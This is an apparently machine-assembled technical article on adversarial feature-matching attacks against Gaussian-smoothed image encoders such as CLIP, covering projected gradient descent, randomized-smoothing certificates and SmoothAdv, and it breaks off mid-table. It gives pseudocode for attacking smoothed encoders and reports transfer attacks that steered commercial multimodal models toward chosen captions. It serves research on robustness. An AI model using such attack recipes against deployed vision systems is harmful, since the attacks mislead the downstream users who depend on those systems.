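# Feature-matching objectives against noise-smoothed encoders, and what certified robustness says about them

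## Encoders, Gaussian smoothing and certified radii

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers representing the input's content. Other programs work from this vector instead of the pixels. A small, deliberate change to the image can move the vector a long way and mislead several of those programs at once. One defence, Gaussian smoothing, encodes many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the resulting vectors. Feature-matching objectives measure how well an attack on an encoder works by comparing the altered input's vector with a fixed reference, usually the vector of the unaltered input. They need no class label. Attackers optimize the objective to push the two vectors apart, but it can also be used in training to keep them close. A certificate of robustness is a proof that a stated property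 of a model holds under every perturbation below a stated size.

### One encoder behind many systems

CLIP is the usual example of a shared encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

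Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.

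Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can classify images without further training. The text encoder turns the class names into vectors, and CLIP assigns each image the class whose vector is most similar to the image's own. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Retrieval works the same way, with a gallery of stored items in place of the class names.

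Multimodal language models instead use the encoder to supply visual input to a language model. The LLaVA model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) multiplies a grid of CLIP features by a trainable matrix and gives the results to a language model as if they were word embeddings. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models, and trained only the connecting layer and the language model. Visual information that the encoder discards never reaches the rest of the system. Newer encoder families such as *SigLIP 2* (2025) serve both for classification by text and as vision encoders for language models.

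Because of this reuse, an attacker who alters an image's feature can also affect the downstream systems that use it, though not equally. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) perturbed images to move their features towards a chosen text, using only the encoder and no access to the downstream systems. On one set of 350 photographs, the attack changed the classification to the chosen class every time and pushed a captioning model towards that class in 57.4% of cases.

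### Bounded perturbations and projected gradient descent

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and the attack budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. Without this limit, the attacker could replace x with a different picture. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, illustrates the permitted region in two dimensions, which is a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

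Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 intensity levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly for images. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so changing each by the same amount gives an ℓ2 length about 388 times that amount. At this size, the ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 that Sawai and Zhou used would allow an ℓ2 length of up to about 49. A guarantee up to ℓ2 length 0.5 would cover all ℓ∞ attacks only up to about a third of one intensity level.

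To search inside the budget, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack. It requires access to the model's gradients. The attacker starts at x, or at a random point near it, and computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside it, and this is the projection. Then the loop begins again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the ℓ∞ version as

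x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) )

where α is the step size, Π is the projection, and "sign" keeps only whether each coordinate of the gradient is positive or negative. For ℓ∞ the projection clips each coordinate's change to at most ε. For ℓ2 it shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer. The loss L can be any differentiable quantity: a classifier's error on the correct label, or the distance between two features.

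The loop finds a bad point, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient attacks rarely miss points with much higher loss on the small image classifiers they studied. They also acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. A defence that distorts the gradients can also make the loop fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

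### Randomized smoothing of a classifier

Many defences withstood the attacks of their day and fell to stronger ones. Randomized smoothing takes another route and replaces the model with a version for which a guarantee is provable. Take any classifier h, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that h is most likely to return when Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, corrupts the input:

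g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( h(x + η) = c )

Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this construction, both weaker than necessary. Cohen and colleagues proved the tight one. Suppose h returns its most likely class with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Then g returns that same class for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

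R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here R is the certified radius, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the base classifier returned the same class for 99% of noisy copies and pB were 0.01, R would rise to about 1.16.

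The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with the known probabilities. With two classes, this classifier is linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the input by δ lowers the probability of the top class under this classifier to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 cuts the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, and one of length 0.64 cuts it to one half, so the top class loses its majority. The argument holds for any network architecture. R cannot be improved without further information, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same pA and pB gives a different smoothed prediction.

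Cohen and colleagues credit two later papers with a more general result that applies beyond votes. For any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average over Gaussian noise can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. The function could be a rescaled similarity between two features instead of the probability of a class.

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on pA, with at most a 0.001 probability that the true pA is below it, and set pB to one minus that bound. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. A count of 90,000 out of 100,000 gives a bound near 0.897, which reduces the radius in the example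 from 0.64 to about 0.63.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on pA is just below 1 and the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. With 100 copies it is about 1.5σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. That is consistent with the figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images in *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting radii without sampling. Ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies, but an attacker just inside the radius can push the vote so close to even that a system with few samples abstains, although the same class would still win the exact vote.

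The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a 224 by 224 colour image has length about 194, while the radius in the example is 0.64. A network trained only on clean images may not recognize such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy data, but accuracy still fell. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25 and a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, which required σ = 1.0, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

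A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certified radius is only the distance within which the predicted class cannot change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks: a model that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified region. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a fixed score of 0.75, which makes it useless but certified everywhere. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also earn a certificate.

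### The smoothed encoder and the clean reference

An encoder returns vectors, so there are no votes to count, and averaging takes the place of the majority. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, define the smoothed encoder as

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ]

where f is the original encoder, with features of length 1, and E denotes the average over the Gaussian noise η. In practice the defender runs a finite number of noisy copies through f and averages the vectors.

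Because f̂(x) is an average of unit vectors, its length is generally less than 1. Two unit vectors at right angles, for example, average to a vector of length 0.71, and f̂(x) gets shorter as the noisy features differ more in direction. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance carry the same information for the features of f, which all have length 1, but they can rank the same attacks differently for f̂ because only Euclidean distance depends on length.

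An attack on features also needs a clean reference to move away from, which is the fixed feature of the unperturbed input. Xia and colleagues use the unsmoothed feature f(x) and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between f̂(x + δ) and f(x) over all perturbations δ of a given ℓ2 length. Because only f̂(x + δ) is smoothed, the similarity is usually below 1 even without an attack. An evaluation that reports only the similarity after an attack therefore mixes the effect of the noise with that of the attack. Comparing f̂(x + δ) with f̂(x) would remove this offset, but it is a different quantity and needs its own certificate.

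The defender's choice of which feature to smooth also matters. In their certification experiments, Xia and colleagues protect the single vector that summarizes the whole image, but a model such as LLaVA takes a grid of features as input. A bound on the summary vector does not by itself cover the grid.

### Attacks and certificates as opposite bounds

Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that breaks a given property of a model at one input, for instance that the class stays the same or that a cosine similarity stays above 0.5. Computing r exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size. Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete even for standard feedforward networks, and that this rules out using it on them in real time.

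Researchers can bound r from above and below. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 2.0 shows that r is at most 2.0. A certificate of radius 0.64 rules out all failures below that length, so r is at least 0.64 (up to the small failure probability of the sampling). These bounds leave open whether a perturbation of length 1.0 could break the property. An attack that fails at 1.0 does not settle the question, because a better attack might succeed. The absence of a certificate at 1.0 does not settle it either, because, as Li and colleagues note, a method may fail to certify an input either because the model is fragile there or because the method is too loose.

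For a linear classifier, the 2019 certified radius of Cohen and colleagues equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For deep networks, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still reports a notable gap between certified and measured robustness, and tries to narrow it by assuming a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. Certifying a larger radius requires some extra assumption of this kind, because the 2019 radius is already the largest that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

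Across a test set, the share of inputs with a certificate is likewise a lower limit on the share that is truly robust, and the share that survives an attack is an upper limit. Clean accuracy is also a crude upper limit, since an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Based on the ImageNet figures at radius 0.5, the true robust accuracy of that smoothed classifier is therefore between about 49% and 67%, and a real attack can only lower the upper figure. This reasoning requires that the attack and the certificate concern the same model, norm and property, so it does not apply when the certificate covers the predicted class and the attack targets a feature.

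## How the objective is built

To attack features with projected gradient descent, the attacker must choose which vectors to compare, which layer to take them from, and how to measure the distance between them. If the encoder is smoothed, the attacker must also choose whether to average the noisy features before measuring the distance or average the distances afterwards.

### From imitating another image to leaving the clean one

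The approach began with an attack that made one image imitate another. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for a small change to the source that would make a network represent it like the guide. If φ(I) stands for the activations that image I produces at a chosen layer, the search solves

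minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < ε

With ε at 10 intensity levels out of 255, the changes were almost invisible. The objective contains no class label, but on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the classifier Caffenet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's class.

At the last layer before the class scores, the distance between the altered image's feature and the guide's averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. By the triangle inequality, the feature had moved at least 88% of that original distance on average, so matching the guide closely also means moving far from the clean feature. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space. The effect did not require training, since the remaining distance at this layer was also 12% with random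 orthonormal weights.

The original search used L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients and requires a lot of computation. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) replaced it with plain gradient steps and allowed any vector as the target. They attacked face recognition systems that store an average feature for each person, computed from up to 50 photographs, and accept a new photograph if its feature is close enough. Twelve attackers, each represented by one photograph, tried to pass for each of about 2,600 people. These systems were easier to fool than the full classification network their features came from.

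An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system needs no guide image. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, short for Feature Disruptive Attack, aimed to corrupt the features at every layer. At each position in a layer, they split the channels into those whose clean activation was above the average and those below it. The attack then raises

log ‖activations that were low‖ − log ‖activations that were high‖

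summed over the layers, where both norms refer to the perturbed image. This is not a distance to f(x), since the clean image only determines which activations belong to which group, but the attack does drive features away from their clean values. On the classifier ResNet-152, the mean cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between clean and attacked features just before the class scores was 0.81, against 0.37 to 0.60 for three label attacks with the same budget. On Inception-V3 the advantage was smaller, 0.55 against 0.41 to 0.51.

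The gap between the label attacks and the feature attack was much wider on a downstream task. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a captioning model fine-tuned from Inception-V3, using perturbations computed only on the original Inception-V3. CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to about 48 under the label attacks and to 4.9 under the feature attack. Captions for images of pure noise scored 2.8.

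In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) gave the simplest form of the untargeted attack. They used the standard projected gradient loop to maximize d(f(x + δ), f(x)), where d can be any divergence that is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The targeted version replaces f(x) with another image's feature and reverses the sign of the step. They also used these attacks to fine-tune encoders.

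Without labels, an attacker needs another way to judge whether a feature has moved far. Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared the distance an attack moved an image's feature with the distances between the features of randomly chosen pairs of images. For all seven standard encoders in their main comparison, a 50-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 intensity levels) produced a median distance larger than 99.9% of the random-pair distances. Almost no attacked image still had its own clean version as its nearest neighbour.

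### Choosing the reference, the distance and the layer

For an untargeted attack on a smoothed encoder, the natural references are the unsmoothed feature f(x) and the smoothed feature f̂(x). The objective includes the offset caused by the noise only when the reference is f(x). In a targeted attack, the reference can be the feature of another image, the average feature of several images (as in the face recognition attacks), or the feature of a text.

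The attacker has to keep the chosen reference fixed, whichever it is, while differentiating the loss. If the encoder is linear and the attacker differentiates ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² with respect to x in both terms, the gradient is zero even if the encoder is very sensitive, because f(x + δ) − f(x) is the same for every x.

The choice between squared Euclidean distance and cosine similarity matters only when the features do not all have length 1. Even then, the gradients of the two objectives often point in similar directions. Rozsa and colleagues used the gradient of the same Euclidean loss to attack face recognition systems based on Euclidean distance and on cosine distance, and changed only the attack's stopping threshold. The choice matters more for a smoothed encoder, because the length of its output varies.

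The choice of layer affects how closely an attack can match the guide's features. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments on Caffenet, with a budget of 10 intensity levels, 12% of the distance to the guide remained at the last layer before the class scores, compared with 66% at the second convolutional layer. Even with 25 levels, 45% remained at the earlier layer. When they reconstructed images from the activations, the guide usually began to appear at the layer the attack targeted, while reconstructions from earlier layers still resembled the source.

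A failed attack on one layer is weak evidence that a network is robust. In a Caffenet fine-tuned to recognize photographic styles, attacks on the layer before the class scores often stalled, while attacks on the scores themselves still succeeded easily. Sabour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning distorted the earlier layer so that Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful loss.

The most direct target in a smoothed encoder is the layer whose output the defender averages. Xia and colleagues attack the image-level feature this way, minimizing its cosine similarity to the clean feature. An attacker can also target an earlier layer or the grid of features that a multimodal model takes as input.

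### Averaging the features or averaging the distances

Let x′ = x + δ be the attacked input. There are two ways to bring the noise into a squared Euclidean objective:

mean of distances: E‖f(x′ + η) − f(x)‖²

distance of the mean: ‖f̂(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first measures how far a typical noisy feature lies from the reference. The second measures how far the defender's averaged feature lies from it. To relate them, split the difference inside the first expression at the average:

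f(x′ + η) − f(x) = [ f(x′ + η) − f̂(x′) ] + [ f̂(x′) − f(x) ]

Squaring the length of the right-hand side gives the two squared lengths and a cross term, which is twice the inner product of the brackets. The second bracket does not depend on the noise, and the first averages to zero because f̂(x′) is by definition the average of f(x′ + η). The cross term therefore disappears on averaging:

E‖f(x′ + η) − f(x)‖² = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x)‖² + E‖f(x′ + η) − f̂(x′)‖²

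The last term is the variance of the noisy features, summed over the feature coordinates. The identity holds for any fixed reference, so f̂(x) or a target's feature could replace f(x).

Features of length 1 simplify both sides. Expanding the mean of distances gives 1 + 1 − 2⟨f̂(x′), f(x)⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, so

E‖f(x′ + η) − f(x)‖² = 2 − 2⟨f̂(x′), f(x)⟩

When features have unit length, the variance is 1 − ‖f̂(x′)‖², and maximizing the mean of distances is equivalent to minimizing the inner product between the smoothed feature and the clean reference. Xia and colleagues bound this inner product in their certificate before converting it into a cosine. At x′ = x, the mean of distances equals 4(1 − S(x)). Here S(x) is the noise-similarity score, defined as (1 + c)/2, where c is the mean cosine similarity between f(x) and the noisy features of x.

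Suppose the input is unattacked, x′ = x, the inner product ⟨f̂(x), f(x)⟩ is 0.8, and f̂(x) has length 0.85. The mean of distances is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. This is the sum of the distance of the mean, 0.85² + 1 − 1.6 = 0.1225, and the variance, 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. The defender's averaging removes the variance, which is about 69% of the mean of distances. Averaging also raises the cosine similarity with the clean reference, from a mean of 0.8 for the individual noisy features to 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94, for their average.

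The objectives can also disagree about which attack is stronger. Consider two attacked versions of one image:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of f̂(x′) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Inner product with f(x) | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity to f(x) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Distance of the mean (squared) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Mean of distances (squared) | 1.10 | 1.76 |

Version B is stronger than the other attack by cosine similarity and by the mean of distances, but weaker by the distance of the mean. Its noisy features scatter so widely that their average lies near the origin, which is at distance 1 from every unit vector. To push the distance of the mean well above 1, an attacker has to make the noisy features point in a similar wrong direction. If the downstream system rescales features to length 1, as CLIP does, cosine similarity measures the damage better. A system that uses the raw average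 is also affected by the change in length.

A real defender averages a finite number n of noisy features, and this average keeps some of the scatter. Its expected squared distance from the reference is

‖f̂(x′) − f(x)‖² + variance/n

With one copy, this is the mean of distances. In the unattacked example, it is 0.4 for one copy, about 0.157 for 8 copies, and about 0.127 for 64.

This effect explains most of a trend that Xia and colleagues report. They measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features for a smoothed LLaVA model that captioned images. As the number of the defender's noisy copies increased from 1 to 4, 8 and 64, the similarity rose from 0.450 to 0.562, 0.590 and 0.609. Suppose that each feature has length 1 and that the inner product between the averaged feature and the clean one stays at 0.450. The expected squared length of an average of n features is ‖f̂(x′)‖²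 plus variance/n. If ‖f̂(x′)‖ is 0.73, chosen to match the result for 64 copies, the predicted similarities for 4 and 8 copies are about 0.56 and 0.58. These are close to the measured values, although the calculation treats all the images as one. The extra copies seem to have raised the similarity mainly by cancelling scatter, with little change in the average's component along the clean feature.

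### Why some objectives need a random start

An untargeted gradient attack on an unsmoothed encoder cannot start at the clean image. The objective ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and an attack that starts there never moves, however fragile the encoder is. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it is already at its maximum of 1 when δ = 0, and the same is true of comparing f̂(x + δ) with f̂(x).

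The gradient formula shows which comparisons are affected. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the attacked feature with respect to the input. For any fixed reference r, the gradient of ‖f̂(x + δ) − r‖² is

2 Jᵀ ( f̂(x + δ) − r )

and the formula for an unsmoothed encoder has f in place of f̂. If r is the same encoder's output at x, the bracket is zero at δ = 0. If r is the unsmoothed f(x) and the attacked feature is smoothed, the bracket is f̂(x) − f(x), which has length 0.35 in the example above. The gradient is then generally non-zero, and the attack can start at the clean image. Targeted attacks can usually start there too, because the source's feature is far from the target's. Rozsa and colleagues' loop does so.

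The gradient at δ = 0 can be zero even when the smoothed feature f̂(x) differs from f(x). One example is an encoder that maps a number x to the point at angle x on the unit circle. Gaussian noise spreads the points symmetrically around that angle, so f̂(x) points in the same direction as f(x) but is shorter, with length 0.88 at σ = 0.5. Small, equal changes to x in either direction turn the smoothed feature away from f(x) by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. A random start avoids such cases and adds almost no computation.

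Petrov and Kwiatkowska avoid the zero gradient by adding a small perturbation to one of the two inputs in their one-step attack, and by starting their iterative attack at a random point within the budget.

The random start does not have to point in a harmful direction. Near δ = 0, the unsmoothed objective is approximately ‖Jδ‖², and its gradient is 2JᵀJδ. Computing the gradient multiplies the current perturbation by JᵀJ, which amplifies the directions that the encoder stretches most. Repeating this and rescaling the result is power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector. Here, that eigenvector is the direction in which a small perturbation moves the feature furthest.

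*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) uses this argument to train classifiers, with the divergence between a classifier's outputs instead of a feature distance. One power iteration was enough for good results on several benchmarks, as long as the random start was not exactly perpendicular to the dominant eigenvector. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) applies the method to the cosine distance between speech features, starting from a random unit vector.

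The approximation doesn't determine the sign of the perturbation, because ‖Jδ‖² is the same for δ and −δ. The true distances can differ at larger perturbations, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) evaluates both signs and keeps the one with the larger divergence. Restarting a feature attack from several random points serves the same purpose.

### The attack loop

The following loop attacks a smoothed encoder within an ℓ2 budget by maximizing the mean of distances. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

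```
inputs: image x, encoder f, noise level σ, budget ε,
        step size α, number of steps T, noise draws per step n

r ← f(x)                                  # fixed clean reference
δ ← random vector with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                 # keep pixel values valid

repeat T times:
    draw fresh noise η1, ..., ηn from N(0, σ²I)
    L ← average over i of ‖f(x + δ + ηi) − r‖²
    g ← gradient of L with respect to δ
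    δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖                   # step uphill
    if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖          # project onto the budget
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

return δ
```

To attack the cosine similarity of the averaged feature instead, the attacker averages the n noisy features into a vector m and sets L to 1 − cos(m, r). For a targeted attack, r is the target's feature and the attacker takes steps that decrease L. If the defence includes other components, the gradient must also pass through them. Xia and colleagues add one network that removes noise from the image before encoding and another that corrects the feature afterwards. In their attacks on the image-level feature, the attacker has access to both networks.

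Repeated steps matter because the encoder is far from linear over the whole perturbation budget. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, the resulting perturbations left at least 80% of the feature distance to the guide. Attacks on the real network cut that distance to half or less in most of the layers they tested. The number of steps can also change how robust an encoder appears. Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared how far the median attack on the encoder PixPro moved an image's features with the feature distances between random pairs of images. The shift was larger than the distance for 14% of pairs after 5 steps, 86% after 10 and 99.9% after 50.

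The random error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of noise draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Suppose the error in one coordinate of a single-draw gradient is Gaussian, with a standard deviation ten times the true value. One draw then gives the correct sign about 54% of the time, and an average of 100 draws gives it about 84% of the time. With too few draws, much of the budget goes into directions that only reflect the noise, and the encoder looks more robust than it is. Gradients that mislead or stall an attack are called obfuscated gradients, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes gradients obstructed by random operations among their forms.

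When the objective is the mean of distances, a gradient estimated from a few draws is noisy but correct on average, so many small steps with a few draws each can work as well as fewer steps with more draws. With n draws per step and T steps, each image takes roughly n × T forward and backward passes, or 6,400 for 64 draws and 100 steps.

When the attacker estimates f̂(x + δ) from n draws, the expected value of the distance of the mean includes an extra variance/n term, so the loss partly rewards scattering the noisy features. This is appropriate if the defender also uses n copies, because the scatter remains in the deployed feature. If the defender averages many more copies, the effort spent on scattering is wasted. The attacker can remove the bias by computing two averages m₁ and m₂ from independent draws and using ⟨m₁ − r, m₂ − r⟩ as the loss, which equals the distance of the mean in expectation.

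The attacker must also draw new noise at every step. If the loop reuses one small set of draws, it can find a perturbation that works with those noise vectors but loses much of its effect on new ones. Fresh noise suits plain gradient steps better than L-BFGS, whose curvature estimates assume that the loss function does not change between steps. An evaluator should rescore the returned perturbation on a larger, independent sample of noise, because reporting the highest loss seen during the loop would favour steps with lucky noise.

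## Why smoothed defences are attacked through features

An attack on an ordinary classifier raises its error on the correct label. A smoothed classifier is harder to attack this way because it outputs the winner of a vote. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the winner, so the gradient of the output is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers have still built label attacks that work against smoothed classifiers, so the case for a feature objective depends on what it adds to those attacks.

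### Label attacks on a smoothed classifier

Although the winner of the vote jumps, the share of noisy copies classified as the correct class y changes smoothly with the input. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages, gives its gradient:

∇P( h(x′ + η) = y ) = E[ (η/σ²) · 1{h(x′ + η) = y} ]

Here x′ is the attacked input, h is the base classifier, and 1{…} is 1 if h returns y and 0 otherwise. An attacker could average the noise vectors for which h still returns y and step in the opposite direction, without differentiating the network. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried an attack based on this identity in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* and found it weak, which they suspected was because the estimate was too noisy.

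A rough calculation for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 3,072 coordinates each, shows that the random error in a sampled gradient can be far larger than the gradient itself. When the vote share is 0.9 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the true gradient of the vote share has length at most 0.18/σ. The random error in an average of 128 draws has length about 4.7/σ, roughly 26 times that maximum.

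Practical label attacks therefore replace the votes with the base network's class probabilities, which have ordinary gradients. Let p(x) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues attack their own smoothed classifiers by maximizing the average loss over the noise:

average of the loss: E[ −log p(x′ + η) ]

The attack took 20 steps of length 0.1, with 1,000 noise draws per step. The paper concedes that maximising the average loss is not the attack objective of interest. To change the prediction, an attacker has to get some other class predicted on at least as many noisy copies as y, and a high average loss does not ensure that.

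Salman and colleagues moved the average inside the logarithm. Their attack, SmoothAdv, maximizes

loss of the average: −log E[ p(x′ + η) ]

This is the loss of a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies, and compare two perturbations:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.9 on nine copies, 10⁻⁹ on one | 0.4 on all ten |
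| Votes for the correct class | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of the loss | 2.17 | 0.92 |
| Loss of the average | 0.21 | 0.92 |

Perturbation A has the higher average loss because the classifier mislabels one noisy copy with extreme confidence, but the correct class still wins the vote nine to one. SmoothAdv ranks the perturbations correctly.

The gradients differ in the same way. With two classes, p depends only on the margin between their scores. The average loss weights each copy's margin by 1 − p, so copies that are already misclassified count most. SmoothAdv's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest for copies near an even split and almost zero for copies that are confidently classified, whether correctly or not.

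Because −log is convex, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average prediction. The average loss is therefore sensible to train on, since lowering it also limits the loss of the average prediction, and Cohen and colleagues use the same inequality to justify training on noisy images. But an attacker who raises the average loss does not necessarily raise the loss of the average prediction.

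Squared feature distances avoid this problem when features have length 1, because their average over the noise then depends on the input only through the smoothed feature. But a label attacker can also avoid it by dropping the logarithm and minimizing E[p(x′ + η)] directly. Salman and colleagues point out that this has the same best perturbation as minimizing log E[p(x′ + η)].

Even with the right formula, the attacker needs enough noise samples. Against the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, SmoothAdv with one noise sample per step did worse than ordinary projected gradient descent on the unsmoothed base classifier. It grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128.

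### Training on the attacked images

Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv for training. At each training step, they attack the current smoothed classifier, add noise to the attacked images, and update the network to classify the noisy copies correctly. They certify the result with the unchanged 2019 procedure, so any gain comes from a better base classifier.

On 500 ImageNet images, the best certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%, while the clean accuracy of the model that achieved it fell from 67% to 65%. The best certified accuracy also rose from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3.0.

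On CIFAR-10, the new models' certified accuracies were higher than the older models' accuracies under the SmoothAdv attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the new models are more robust, not just easier to certify.

The ImageNet gain cannot show whether the average over noise draws belongs inside or outside the logarithm, although the gain is often credited to SmoothAdv's formula. To save computation, Salman and colleagues used one noise draw per image on ImageNet, with one or two attack steps. With one draw, both formulas reduce to −log p(x′ + η₁), so the gain must come from including noise in the attack and training on the result.

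The CIFAR-10 comparisons are consistent with this. Training on attacks against the unsmoothed base classifier gave lower certified accuracy, even when noise was added to the attacked images afterwards. More draws, up to eight, tended to raise certified accuracy further.

Salman and colleagues used the same noise draws at every step of the attack and again in the training update, which they say stabilizes the attack. Reusing draws is risky in an evaluation, but the risk matters less in training because the network learns from the same noisy copies that the attack used.

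### What a feature objective adds

The simplest argument for feature objectives is that an encoder returns a vector rather than a label, so a label loss is undefined until someone attaches a task. Xia and colleagues make a related complaint that randomized smoothing's guarantees are tied to particular prediction settings, while one encoder may serve many.

The argument is easy to overstate, because an attacker does not need human labels. Xia and colleagues give a general definition of an attack in which the loss compares the model's output on the attacked input with its output on the clean input, so the clean prediction can stand in for the label. If CLIP classifies images by comparing them with class names, those names provide everything else a label loss needs. A feature objective is necessary only when the attacker does not know the downstream task.

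Altering one feature can also disturb every system that uses it, as Ganeshan and colleagues' attack on a captioning model showed. Xia and colleagues cite similar results for commercial systems. AttackVLM, an early attack on CLIP and BLIP features, transferred well to open models but poorly to closed ones. Later attacks that align features across several encoders at once pushed commercial models, including GPT-4o, towards a chosen caption more than 90% of the time.

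These systems were not smoothed, however, and reach across tasks does not make an attack the strongest one on any single task. A downstream task may ignore most of the directions in which a feature can move. Take two class vectors, a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the clean feature (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.60 to a and 0.48 to b, so the system chooses a. Two attacks might move the feature as follows:

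| | Clean | After a feature attack | After a label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0.55, 0.20, 0.81) |
| Cosine similarity to the clean feature | 1 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| Similarity to a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
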